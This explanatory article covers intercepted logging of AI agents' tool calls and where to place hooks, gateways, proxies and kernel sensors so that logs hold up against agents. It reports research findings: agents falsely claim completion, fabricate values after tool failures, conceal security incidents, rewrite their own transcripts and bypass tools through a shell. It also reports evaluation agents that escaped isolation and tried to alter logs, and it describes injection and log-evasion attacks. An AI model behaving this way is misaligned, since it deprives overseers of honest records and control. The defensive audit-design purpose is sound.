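# Logging an AI agent's API calls in middleware, outside the agent's control

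## How an agent's action reaches the outside world and where it can be recorded

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop and that can use tools to request actions such as a database lookup, an email or a payment. Many of these tools are thin layers over an API (application programming interface), the set of requests that one program accepts from another. Anyone who runs an agent will eventually need a record of what it did, for example when a customer disputes a charge. Agent-invoked logging creates a record only if the agent calls a logging tool or mentions the action in its output. In intercepted logging, the surrounding software writes an entry whenever a call passes through it, whatever the agent outputs. This is usually done in middleware, which is code that sits between the agent's request and its execution and runs on every call that takes that path.

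For example, suppose an online shop's customer-support agent refunds $80 on order 4471 through a payment API.

### The path of a refund

A customer writes that order 4471 never arrived. The harness, which is the program that runs the model, carries out its tool calls and returns the results, sends this message to the model together with a list of available tools. Each tool has a name, a description and a schema that fixes which arguments it takes. (Refunding a lost order is one of the sample uses in OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers.) The model's reply contains a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments:

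```
{"id": "call_17", "name": "issue_refund",
 "arguments": {"order_id": "4471", "amount_usd": 80}}
```

At this point the tool call is only text in the model's response, and no money moves unless the harness acts on it. The harness parses the text, looks up the function that the shop's developers wrote for `issue_refund`, and calls it with the arguments. Middleware, if the shop has any, runs at this step. The function then builds an HTTP request, adds the shop's secret key for the payment service (which the model never needs to see), and sends the request over the network. The payment service checks the key, enters the refund in its own records, and replies. The harness puts that reply into a tool result with the same call identifier and sends the conversation back to the model, which may emit another tool call or tell the customer that the refund is on its way. Anthropic's *How tool use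 works* describes this as a `while` loop that runs the tools and continues for as long as the model's response ends in a tool request.

The shop could record the refund at several interception points along this path. An interception point is a place where software observes and records a call before it takes effect, and what the record can contain depends on where that point is. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the application already knows. Its example is a `submit_refund()` function with no parameters, to which the application's code adds the order ID. If the shop is built this way, the tool call doesn't contain the order number, 4471, so a log of the model's output would show a refund but not which order it was for.

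The agent's closing message to the customer is the weakest evidence of what the agent did. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ring-0 by Default*, a comparison of agents with operating systems, that an agent can claim to have run a command that it never ran. No operating system has to handle an operation that is claimed but not performed. An agent could write "I have refunded your 80 dollars" after a refund, after a failed request, or without sending a request.

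### Why the surrounding code can always write a record

According to Anthropic's guide, "The model never runs anything on its own." Another program has to execute the request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the same division of labour in its review of the field. It defines a tool invocation broadly, as any request through a model that causes an outside system to read, write, compute, send or act on information, so looking up order 4471 and refunding it both count.

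This asymmetry is what intercepted logging rests on. The refund cannot happen until code outside the model carries it out, so that code can write a record, and the model has no means to decline. Compare two designs. In the first, logging is one more tool:

```
# Agent-invoked logging: the model may call write_log, or not
tool issue_refund(order_id, amount):
    return payment_api.refund(order_id, amount)

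tool write_log(message):
    append(log, message)
```

The model refunds with one call and logs with another, and nothing ties the two together. It may leave out the log call because a hostile customer message told it to, because the instruction to log dropped out of a long conversation, or for no reason that anyone can find. It may also log 8 dollars. In the second design the harness sends every tool call through a wrapper:

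```
# Intercepted logging: every tool call goes through run_tool
function run_tool(call):
    append(log, now(), call.id, call.name, call.arguments)
    result = tools[call.name](call.arguments)
    append(log, now(), call.id, result)
    return result
```

This log works whether or not the model is told about it. The model can avoid an entry only by not making the call, in which case no refund is issued. The pseudocode leaves open the design question of what should happen when `append` itself fails. Researchers use the same principle when they test agents. The test framework in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) collects logs of every tool call and resource access, along with snapshots of the environment before and after each run, instead of using the agents' own accounts.

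Some tools bypass the shop's wrapper by design. Anthropic runs web search, web fetching and a code sandbox on its own servers, and the work is usually finished by the time the shop's application receives the response. The model still executes nothing itself, but only Anthropic can record a call before it runs, so the shop is limited to logging what Anthropic reports.

The wrapper also shifts trust from the model to the harness, so logging there protects against misreporting by the model but not by the harness. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026), a system that intercepts tool calls before execution, treats the model as untrusted and its own interception code as trusted. *Hearsay* (2026) considers a harness that falsifies its own record. In the hardest case, the harness gives the model the same false result that it writes in the log, so even a separate record of the model's traffic contains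 the falsehood.

### When the agent can run its own code

The asymmetry is strongest when the agent has only a few fixed tools, such as looking up an order, refunding it and answering the customer. Many agents also have a shell, a tool that runs text as commands on the machine. The model still only produces output, but some of that output is now a program that runs with whatever permissions the harness gives it. If the log is a file on the same machine under the same user account, a command can edit or delete it. The wrapper will have recorded that command, but the command can erase that record too because it is in the same file.

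According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents keep a simple log file in JSON, a common text format, and malicious tools or add-ons can overwrite it. Li and colleagues tested three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, in isolated containers with the same model behind each. In the permission mode named "bypass", Claude Code and Codex CLI could both rewrite their own session transcripts. Gemini CLI blocked the attempt, but only because a filter happened to reject the form of the command; the file itself was not protected. The team also planted a forged entry in each transcript and resumed the session. All three agents loaded the entry as a message from the user in all eight of their runs. These experiments show what the software permits, and the team makes no claim about how often a model would do such things unprompted.

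An agent with a shell can also bypass the individual tools. Gemini CLI's file tool refuses to write outside the agent's working folder, but in all five runs with a real model, the model wrote the file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had refused. A log call placed inside one tool would likewise miss actions taken through the shell. The agent may also find the API keys it needs, because programs often keep them in environment variables, and under all three harnesses a process could read the environment variables of another process of the same user. With the payment key, a shell command could send the refund request directly, without running `issue_refund`.

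### The reference monitor

This problem in computer security predates language models. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the conclusions of an expert panel. The panel thought the main danger was what it called the malicious user, someone with legitimate access who can write and run programs on the machine. It proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to other programs, data or devices against a list of what its user may do.

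Anderson required any such mechanism to be tamper proof, always invoked, and "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests". He considered the first requirement obvious, since a mechanism that someone can alter protects nothing. If the system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the first and third requirements themselves. The tests must be demonstrably complete, because otherwise nobody can know that the mechanism works correctly in every case.

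The report applies these requirements to a Honeywell computer of the day. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Even if the whole operating system counted as the monitor, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions made it far too large to analyse. A five-line logging wrapper inside a big harness has a similar problem. The wrapper is easy to verify, but any other code in the harness that can execute a tool or write to the log is also part of the logging mechanism and needs verifying too.

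Anderson did allow that even an existing machine could host a secure query system, as long as its users had only the query facilities and could not use them for general programming. The builders still had to be trustworthy, since one of them could leave a hidden way in. Nearly the same distinction separates a support agent with three fixed tools from one with a shell.

Li and colleagues judge current agent defences by the same requirements. A rule in the prompt, such as "always log refunds", meets none of them, because the model may not follow it, hostile text in the same input can override it, and nobody can verify in advance what a neural network will do with it. Hooks that intercept tool calls do much better, but the team adds that an agent can still bypass a check outside the model by taking a path the check does not cover.

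Whether a check is always invoked depends on the whole system, so someone has to count the paths. *Causality Laundering* (2026) claims all three properties for a proxy that runs as a separate process between the model's client and a tool server. The proxy sees everything under the assumed deployment, in which no other route exists. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes an operating system that checks agents' tool calls in its kernel. The paper first claimed that all 123 paths from agent to system went through the check, but a later version withdraws this. A new count found 59 paths, 43 of which passed through a check.

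### What "cannot suppress" requires

Vendors and researchers like to say that an agent cannot suppress its log. The claim breaks down into three conditions, and each of them can fail while the other two hold:

1. Every action passes the interception point.
2. The software writes a record whatever the agent outputs.
3. The stored record is beyond the agent's reach.

Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be small, which is not on the list, gives an outsider grounds to believe that the listed conditions are true.

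*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) considers an attacker who controls what the agent reads but cannot modify the harness or its log store. The stored record is therefore safe, but the attacker can still cause gaps in it, for example by steering the agent onto an unlogged side channel that bypasses the interception point. *Kairos* (2026) similarly notes that monitors placed where the harness dispatches tool calls capture only the actions that an agent declares. For a shell command, `run_tool` would record the text of the command but not the network requests it triggers.

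In the attacker's other methods, the call passes through the logger but isn't recorded properly. If the logger uses a second language model to extract the important fields, a carefully worded message can cause that model to omit one, so the log's content again depends on a model's output. Code that copies the arguments verbatim avoids this problem. The attacker can also overflow the log's buffer. If the shop's logger discards new entries when the buffer is full, a few thousand order lookups just before the refund might keep the refund out of the log.

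The design in *Agentic process evidence* (2026) keeps both the log store and the key that signs the log outside the tools that the agent can call. This is a stricter requirement than denying the agent a shell. Yuan and colleagues describe an agent that summarises customer feedback. Text planted in the feedback leads it to emit a database command that reads the users table and then deletes a table named `audit_log`. If the log is in the database that the agent queries, under the same credentials, one ordinary tool call deletes the whole log, including the entry for that call.

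Even when all three conditions hold, the log does not stop anything. The wrapper records the refund and then pays it, so if the customer lied or the model typed 800 for 80, the shop has an accurate record of a bad refund. A reference monitor sits at the same point on the path as a logger, but it also refuses any call its list does not allow. AEGIS both logs and blocks calls from that point. It suspends each tool call until a separate service returns allow, block or pending, and a pending call waits up to five minutes for a human decision. In a local test this added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, which is little compared with the time a model takes to respond. Wrong flags are a bigger problem than the delay. AEGIS wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, and blocking a legitimate refund by mistake leaves a customer without 80 dollars, whereas a logger would only have added a mistaken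 note to the file.

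## Logs the agent writes compared with logs written around it

A shop that wants a record of its refunds could give the agent a `write_log` tool and add a line to the prompt telling it to log each one. This takes minutes and leaves the rest of the harness unchanged. The resulting log is probably good enough to help a developer debug or a colleague take over a conversation. It is not good enough if someone may later need it to settle a dispute or find out what a misbehaving agent did, because the agent can forget to write an entry, misdescribe what it did, follow someone's instruction to leave the action out, or conceal it.

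Most of the relevant studies examine the final report an agent writes for its user, and few examine anything like a logging tool. Final reports and agent-written logs are both a model's account of its own actions, so the same failures probably occur in both, but the rates may differ.

### Forgotten entries

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final messages with the tool calls the harness recorded in 5,115 sessions with real developers. On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the actions, but this figure mostly reflects how short the reports are. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims, each of which the method matched to at most one action. A four-claim report on a 59-action session could therefore cover at most 7% of the actions.

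An agent's summary of its work can't be used as a log. When another model estimated from the summary alone how many actions of each type the agent had taken, it scored 0.20 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A support agent that makes only three calls would presumably mention a larger share of them.

These coding agents were not required to list their actions. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) tested agents that were required to report their progress. It used a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers, and added an instruction to end every message to the customer with a tag naming the current stage of the task. On the telecom tasks, seven of eleven deployments (a deployment is a model with its particular settings) included the tag at 93 to 100% of the points where it was due. The other four included it at only 0.6 to 10.1%. Whether an agent includes the tag therefore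 depends heavily on the model, and a team that switches models could lose most of its log even if its code stays the same.

The tags that agents included were also sometimes wrong. In two of the deployments, the agent named the correct stage in over 90% of cases before acting and in 87 to 89% after finishing, but in only 6 to 12% while the work was under way. Mid-task, it usually named a stage that the task had already passed. GPT-6 Astra wrapped its tags in JSON, so a strict parser counted every one as wrong. With the wrapper removed, its tags were correct in every mid-task case and in 48% of cases at completion.

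In a second, scripted test, Wang and colleagues found that reports were missing mostly at points where the agent had an action available or pending. The agent often made the next tool call instead of reporting. This is especially bad for a refund log, which needs entries when the agent acts. Reminders in the prompt did not generally fix the problem.

Agents sometimes skip required tool calls, and a log call is one of these. *MANTRA* (2026), a benchmark that checks whether agents follow rules about which tools to use and when, found that the agent never made a required call in 58% of failed checks and made a forbidden call in 20%. These are shares of failed checks, so they don't show how often an agent would skip `write_log` overall.

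### Wrong descriptions

Even when an agent writes a log entry, the entry can be false. In the refund example, this is most likely when the payment request fails. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that after a tool failed, agents stated a value they did not have or invented a reason for withholding one in 10 to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the outer part of the tool's response, such as a status field, signalled the failure.

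If the payment service returns a normal-looking response without a refund number, the agent has to infer that something went wrong, and it may make up a number and log it. Adding one sentence to the prompt that named a failure state the agent could report cut made-up answers by about a factor of ten. That sentence is worth adding whatever kind of log a shop keeps, though the remaining false entries will look like any others.

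Two related studies also found that agents make false reports. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found confident fabrication in 6 to 26% of runs with a tool fault. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) used AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps where a database shows whether the agent succeeded. Among agents that explicitly declare a task complete, the agent falsely claimed success in 75.8% of failures.

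Agents also misreport their work when nothing has broken. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models file-review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service. They used the recorded tool calls to determine which files each agent had opened, with a lenient standard that counted a file as opened if the agent saw even one line unique to it. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent missed at least one file. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap.

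Runs that made false claims missed 58.2% of the defects the team had planted, compared with 32.4% in runs that opened every file. The team made the jobs demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, and developed them mainly by testing Claude Opus, so the rates don't transfer directly to a refund desk.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work. That share grew over time, even as episodes overall became less frequent. The count excludes false reports that the developer believed, which do the most harm in a log.

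The errors may also be biased toward the agent's plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the further an agent departed from the plan it had announced, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the recorded actions (correlation 0.55). If the support agent announces that it will look up the parcel and then refund the customer, but skips the lookup, its log entry might include the lookup anyway. In one session, the agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched the test files, not run them. They don't treat such cases as lies, since the agent may well have "believed" it had reached the state it reported.

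### Instructions to leave something out

Hostile text can override the shop's instruction to log, whether it comes from the customer or another source. Li and colleagues note that an agent acts with the same full authority whether it is responding to files, tool output or the user's own requests, and that even a tool's description can contain instructions.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that finds and summarises a company's documents, had a similar logging fault in 2025. Microsoft's audit log is supposed to show which files Copilot used on a person's behalf. On 4 July, Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio was testing another product against the log when he noticed that it sometimes failed to show them. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, whether the log properly recorded Copilot's use of a file depended on the form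 of the answer. A user could choose that form, so a departing employee could have read files without leaving a usable trace. Korman concluded that the gap could also arise by chance.

Korman reported the fault, and Microsoft told him that a full fix would be out on 17 August. Microsoft rated the problem "important" and did not assign it a CVE, the public identifier through which customers usually learn of a vulnerability. On 14 August it told him it had no plans to disclose the problem. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had reported the same problem a year earlier.

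The accounts differ on what was missing from the audit log. Korman's article for Pistachio describes the log as "empty" in these cases, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* likewise describes file access that generated no audit log entries. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* says the entry existed but lacked the file's name. Korman's "empty" could fit either version. Office 365 for IT Pros relied on his article and tested Copilot only after the fix, so it did not observe the fault itself.

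*Auditable Agents* (2026) defines coverage as the share of relevant actions that appear in the log at all, and fidelity as the extent to which the entries contain the fields needed to reconstruct what happened. Someone who searches the log for a leaked file finds nothing if the entry is missing (a failure of coverage) or lacks the file's name (a failure of fidelity). With an incomplete entry, though, an investigator might still learn that a certain person used Copilot at a certain time.

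None of these accounts includes a root cause from Microsoft. The logging code plausibly took the file names from the references in Copilot's finished answer instead of recording them when Copilot fetched the files. That would explain why the form of the answer affected the log, but another fault could have done the same. After the fix, Office 365 for IT Pros asked Copilot to summarise a document without linking to or citing it, and the audit record listed the files Copilot had used.

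Microsoft's software wrote this log without Copilot having to call a logging tool. The design was much closer to intercepted logging than to agent-invoked logging, but the content of the record still depended on what the model produced. Anyone judging a vendor's log should therefore check when the software collects the data for each entry. Platform logs can also have gaps unrelated to model output. Datadog Security Labs found that Microsoft 365's activity logs lacked some events for changes to the settings of Copilot Studio agents, although Microsoft documents these events as logged.

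### Concealment

An omission alone doesn't show that the agent was hiding something. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, planted a file in the agent's workspace that could run unwanted code when the agent's script loaded it in place of a trusted library. A monitor outside the agent's environment recorded every change to the files. The planted code ran in 62 of 90 trials across 15 models, and 49 of those 62 trials ended with no mention of the security problem. Three reports denied that the code had run, one of them after the independent logs had recorded 19 runs. Some of the agents had probably not understood what was happening, but a manager who read only the final reports would still have missed most of the incidents.

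*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) offers better evidence of what agents "knew". It examined agents that cheated on tasks in which a test contradicted the specification. In 454 of 467 cases, both judges found that the agent had recognised the contradiction in its reasoning. What the agents then told the user varied widely by model.

*Unfinished-Bench* (2026) sorted the final reports that agents wrote after breaking a rule. For the six models with the most violations, its counts add up to 119 reports:

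- 49 falsely reported that the agent had complied.
- 44 described the action without calling it a violation.
- 24 disclosed the violation, most of them with a justification.
- 2 left it out.

The 44 would still have been usable as log entries, because a reader could see what the agent did and judge it, but the 49 would have misled the reader. Two other models never falsely reported compliance, although the sample had only 10 runs of one and 5 of the other.

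An agent might also try to change an existing record. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its August report on the incident, OpenAI states that models sometimes tried to alter their outputs or message logs, but that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors read. This is OpenAI's own account, and it covers only observed attempts, while a successful attempt might have been harder to observe.

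A separate investigation of the incident, cited in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, found spoofed tool calls in about 7% of transcripts. If a spoofed call is only text that looks like a call, it would not appear in a log of the calls the harness carried out. Surapani and colleagues report that the cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has called for logs that resist tampering by the agent systems themselves. A log the agent writes can't fully meet that demand, even in protected storage, because the agent can write false entries in it.

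### What the agent can add

The wrapper's entry for order 4471 shows an $80 refund and the time, but not whether the agent paid because the parcel was lost, because it misread the returns policy, or because the customer's message contained a disguised instruction. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026), a proposal for securing agents that call tools, argues that an attack through planted text is hard to distinguish from an agent's own harmful mistake without a trace of the decision. If the agent refuses a refund, no payment call passes through the wrapper, so the reason can only be found in what the agent writes.

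The reason an agent gives may still be wrong. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite earlier research in which models' stated reasoning differed from the process that produced their answers. An entry that reads "parcel lost in transit" is good evidence that the agent wrote those words, but weaker evidence that it paid for that reason.

The shop can at least make `reason` a required argument of `issue_refund`. The harness then rejects any call without it, and the wrapper stores it along with the amount. The agent has to give a reason for every refund, though it may give a bad one.

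### Keeping both

| | Agent-invoked logging | Intercepted logging |
|---|---|---|
| What creates an entry | The agent calls a logging tool or mentions the action | A call passes the interception point |
| The agent forgets | No entry | Entry as usual |
| The agent misdescribes the action | False entry | Entry with the actual arguments and result |
| Someone tells the agent to leave it out | The agent may comply | No effect, unless the software takes its data from the agent's answer |
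| The agent conceals the action | Missing or false entry | Entry as usual, if the agent cannot reach the stored log |
| The action bypasses the interception point | The agent may still mention it | No entry |
| Reasons for an action | Stated, perhaps wrongly | Absent, unless the call includes them |
| A decision not to act | The agent can explain it | No entry |

In five of these rows the agent's account is the weaker record or no better, but in the last three it can contain something that the intercepted log lacks. Storing both costs little. The shop should mark which program or model wrote each entry and treat the agent's entries as claims to be checked:

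```
{"call_id": "call_17", "writer": "wrapper", "tool": "issue_refund",
 "order_id": "4471", "amount_usd": 80, "result": "succeeded"}

{"call_id": "call_17", "writer": "agent", "type": "claim",
 "text": "Refunded 80 dollars on order 4471, parcel lost in transit",
 "check": {"order_id": "supported", "amount": "supported",
           "reason": "undecidable"}}
```

The software that stores the entries has to fill in `writer` and `check`, since an agent that could set them could pass off a claim as a fact. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) similarly requires that records name their writers and that the rule for deciding whether a claim about an agent holds be fixed before anyone runs the check. The paper also allows a claim to be undecidable, which fits this case because the wrapper's log has no information about the parcel. The paper did not test its method.

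Disagreements between the two records are useful too. If the wrapper logged a refund that the agent never mentioned, the agent's account is incomplete, but the shop still has a record of the refund. If the agent claims a refund and the wrapper has no matching call, the agent may have made it up, or the refund may have gone through a route the wrapper doesn't cover. The payment service's records can show which. The agent's account is therefore worth keeping even if it is unreliable, because it can reveal gaps in the shop's own logging. *Agentic process evidence* warns that even signed logs can have such gaps, because a valid signature doesn't show that every session was logged.

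Ordinary code should do as much of the checking as possible, because language models are poor judges of these claims. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model decide whether the recorded actions supported an agent's claims, it accepted 67% of a sample of 99, while a human coder accepted 36%. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, two model judges agreed only moderately when they sorted agents' behaviour into types (0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement), but closely when they compared an agent's answer with a known correct one (0.91). Code can compare the order number and the amount exactly. A person should check the stated reason, for example by asking the courier whether the parcel for order 4471 ever arrived.

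## Choosing where to intercept the calls

The wrapper `run_tool` records the refund inside the harness, but other software along the refund's path can record it too. A shop can place its logger in the agent's own process, a gateway for tools, a proxy for outgoing network traffic, or the kernel (the core of the operating system), listed here from nearest the model to farthest. The payment service at the end of the path keeps its own log.

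Surapani and colleagues compared six places for a control that can refuse tool calls. A control close to the model has more information about the task, but an agent can bypass it more easily. A control close to the resource is harder to bypass but has less information. Loggers face the same trade-off. With invented details, the refund on order 4471 might leave these traces:

```
Hook in the agent's process
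  call_17  issue_refund  {"order_id": "4471", "amount_usd": 80}

Tool gateway
  client support-agent  tools/call  issue_refund
  {"order_id": "4471", "amount_usd": 80}

Network proxy that decrypts traffic
  POST /refunds  {"payment": "pay_9302", "amount": 8000, "currency": "usd"}

Kernel sensor
  process 2210  connect  203.0.113.20 port 443

Payment service
  key ending 7f3c  refund rf_5518  payment pay_9302  80.00 USD  succeeded
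```

Only the first two entries contain the order number, because the payment service handles payments, not the shop's orders. The kernel entry doesn't even show that this was a refund. If the payment API has a free reference field, the shop's code should put the order number and the call identifier in it. Both would then also appear in the proxy's log and the payment service's log.

### Hooks and patches in the agent's process

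*SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a harness for personal agents, defines a hook as a function that a developer attaches to a named event, such as the moment before or after a tool call. The harness runs the function whenever the event occurs, and the function can log, change or block the call. Splunk's *Middleware* documents a ready-made logger of this kind for agents built with the LangChain framework. The developer adds one component when creating the agent, and it records each tool call's name, arguments, output and duration, along with the messages to and from the model. An investigator can then read the refund next to the customer's complaint and the model's reply, which is more context than any position further out offers.

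A hook doesn't record what happens inside a tool. If `issue_refund` times out and sends the payment request again, the hook still logs one call. What a hook can record also depends on its exact placement. *guardscope* (2026), a comparison of runtime controls for agents, includes an in-process design that can inspect the argument values but not the tool's name or the session. Its entry for the refund would contain 4471 and 80, with nothing to indicate that money was involved.

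Hooks add little delay because the call doesn't wait for another service, but they are the easiest loggers to switch off. A developer can create a second agent and forget to set the `middleware` parameter, and an agent with a shell may be able to edit the file that sets it.

AEGIS (Yuan et al., March 2026) intercepts calls by patching SDKs (software development kits), the libraries a program uses to call a model. It replaces functions in these libraries while the program is running, rather than using a framework's hooks. The developer imports a package and adds the line `agentguard.auto()`, and the rest of the agent's code stays the same. The patches support 14 frameworks in Python, JavaScript and Go.

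When the model's response contains a tool call, the patched SDK extracts the name and arguments and sends them over HTTP to the Gateway, a separate service that decides on the call. The Gateway collects all the text in the arguments, compares it with 22 patterns typical of attacks, and checks it against the operator's policies. It also keeps a signed record.

The patched SDK only consults this Gateway, and the agent's process then runs the tool, so the refund doesn't pass through the Gateway despite its name. AEGIS therefore stores its records outside the agent's process but intercepts calls inside it, where anyone who can change the process can remove the patch. The patch also reads the arguments as the model wrote them. If the shop's code fills in the order number later, as OpenAI recommends, the AEGIS record won't contain it.

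Yuan and colleagues measured their median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 consecutive calls on a local deployment. Their text gives 14.7 milliseconds for the 95th percentile and 23.1 for the 99th, but the labels in their latency chart give 16.1 and 20.8, with a median of 8.1. They don't explain the difference, which might come from two separate runs. Neither set of figures predicts the delay if the Gateway runs in another data centre. Yuan and colleagues also don't list storing the record among the steps they measured, so the logging itself may add further delay.

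AEGIS's other results are about blocking. It stopped all 48 attacks in a suite its own team put together, and its six false alarms were all legitimate database queries with an OR condition. These results show how well its patterns separate attacks from ordinary calls. The evaluation covered attacks, delay and false alarms, but didn't test whether the log was complete. Anyone who wants AEGIS mainly as a logger has to judge completeness from its design, which leaves out calls that don't go through the patched client.

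### A gateway for tools

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A company that offers an MCP server for its product doesn't need to build a separate integration for each agent that supports the protocol. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) distinguishes hosts, servers, and clients. The host is the application that runs the agent. A server is a program that offers tools, on the same machine or elsewhere. The host creates one client for each server, and that client handles all communication with it. The full conversation stays with the host, and servers receive only what they need.

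The release announcement by Model Context Protocol (2026) for the July 2026 version includes a sample request. Adapted to the refund and shortened, it looks like this:

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: issue_refund

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 17, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "issue_refund",
            "arguments": {"order_id": "4471", "amount_usd": 80}}}
```

An MCP gateway sits between the clients and the servers. The harness connects to one address, and the gateway forwards each call to the right server and passes the result back, so it can record both. The two `Mcp-` headers are new in this version and allow a gateway to route a call without parsing the body. A logger should still parse the body, because the headers would show that a call was a refund but not its amount or order.

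The July version also removed the protocol's session identifier. Each request is now self-contained and carries the name and version of the client application. A gateway that serves many customer conversations can't use the protocol to identify which calls belong to the same conversation. The harness, not the model, should therefore attach its own conversation identifier to each call.

The gateway also lacks the customer's message and the model's reasoning, so it can't show why the agent issued a refund. It relies on the credential sent with the call to identify the agent. In *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026), an MCP proxy reads the agent's role from a signed token, and the security argument assumes that the token issuer is trustworthy. Someone who stole the signing key could make the log name the wrong agent.

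The gateway's administrators can switch it off, but an agent can't as long as the gateway runs on another machine and the agent has no login there. Anyone who can edit the harness's settings, however, may be able to connect the harness directly to the refund tool's server. To prevent this, the shop should configure that server to accept requests only from the gateway.

A gateway adds little processing time. Uppala's proxy took a median of 1.5 milliseconds to answer a request for the list of tools, or 2.8 including the local connection. *Cartograph* (2026) reports that its gateway added about 5 milliseconds, or 0.8%, over 10 trials. The percentage is low partly because every call, with or without the gateway, launched a new tool server, which alone took about 400 milliseconds.

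Moving the gateway to another machine protects it from the agent but probably causes most of the delay. *MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) measured 0.39 milliseconds for an MCP call over HTTP within one machine and estimated 62 milliseconds for a call through a remote proxy in the same region. That delay hardly matters for a refund, but a coding agent that makes hundreds of calls would lose some seconds per session.

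Installing a gateway can also change how well the agent works. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven gateways of two types. Flattened gateways show the agent every tool at once, and hierarchical ones give it a few search tools for finding the others. With GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's agent framework, agents completed 75.3% of ordinary tasks through flattened gateways but only 47.5% through hierarchical ones. With GPT-5.4 the gap almost disappeared (87.2% and 85.1%). But when the team added 1,500 irrelevant tools, the flattened gateways used far more tokens with GPT-5.4, rising from an average of about 8,300 per turn to 233,300, while the hierarchical ones stayed below 13,000. A support agent with three tools doesn't need a hierarchical gateway. The team ran each task once, so small differences in the results mean little.

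The type of gateway also affects the harness's own log. With Strata, a hierarchical gateway, the agent runs every tool through a single tool called `execute_action`. With Bifrost, it writes Python code and passes it to `executeToolCode`. A hook in the harness would record these generic names, and an action such as a refund would appear only in the arguments or the code, so the gateway's log would be much easier to search.

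### A proxy for outgoing traffic

A network proxy receives requests from the agent's machine and forwards them to the internet. Unlike a tool gateway, it handles all web traffic, so it can record a refund whether `issue_refund` or a script sent it. Because it logs each request as it leaves the machine, it also captures repeated attempts and any values that the shop's code added after the model's tool call.

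A proxy can read an agent's API calls only if it decrypts the traffic, because programs normally encrypt web requests with TLS (Transport Layer Security). The usual solution is to make the agent's machine trust a certificate that belongs to the proxy. The proxy then opens one encrypted connection to the agent's program and another to the service it calls, and can read everything that passes between them. *ShieldNet* (2026) used a proxy like this to study the network traffic of agents' tools. It also had to block QUIC, a newer way of carrying web traffic, because some clients would otherwise have used it to bypass the proxy.

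A program can ignore a proxy setting, so the setting alone does not guarantee that all traffic goes through the proxy. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a system for restricting coding agents, enforces the route at the level of system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. It lets a program connect only to the proxy or to its own machine. The proxy then receives the method, address and body of each web request.

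The proxy doesn't record the tool name or the conversation. If two customers receive 80 dollars in the same second, only a shared identifier or a payment number will show which request came from which tool call. The proxy also doesn't record actions that stay on the machine, such as deleting a file.

Whoever administers the machine's network rules and certificates can turn the proxy off, so the agent must not have administrator rights. Running the proxy takes ongoing work, because someone has to install its certificate in every environment the agent uses and deal with programs that reject it. The decrypted traffic includes the payment key, so the proxy becomes a target for attackers.

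### Sensors in the kernel

A program must make a system call to the kernel to open a file, start another program or use the network, which makes the kernel a good place to observe an agent with a shell. On Linux, operators now often do this with eBPF (originally "extended Berkeley Packet Filter"), which lets them load small programs into the kernel and attach them to events such as system calls. The kernel verifies each program before running it, to make sure that it will finish and accesses only permitted memory. According to *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026), eBPF can add much less overhead than ptrace, an older method that switches between the kernel and a separate monitoring program.

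In the comparison by *guardscope*, the kernel-level design checked the most paths, 13 of 15 unconditionally. One of the other two was a tool that runs entirely inside the agent's process. The other was work submitted to a background service, which the design checked only with certain hooks in place. But it had access only to details like file paths and network addresses, not to the tool or session, and it also picked up processes unrelated to the agent. The refund would look like a connection to some address on port 443. *AgentBouncer* points out that installing a software package and sending stolen data to an attacker can both look like that too.

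In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the missing meaning by combining two streams of data. They argue that logging inside agent frameworks needs constant updates and that a single shell command can escape it, while kernel and network interfaces rarely change.

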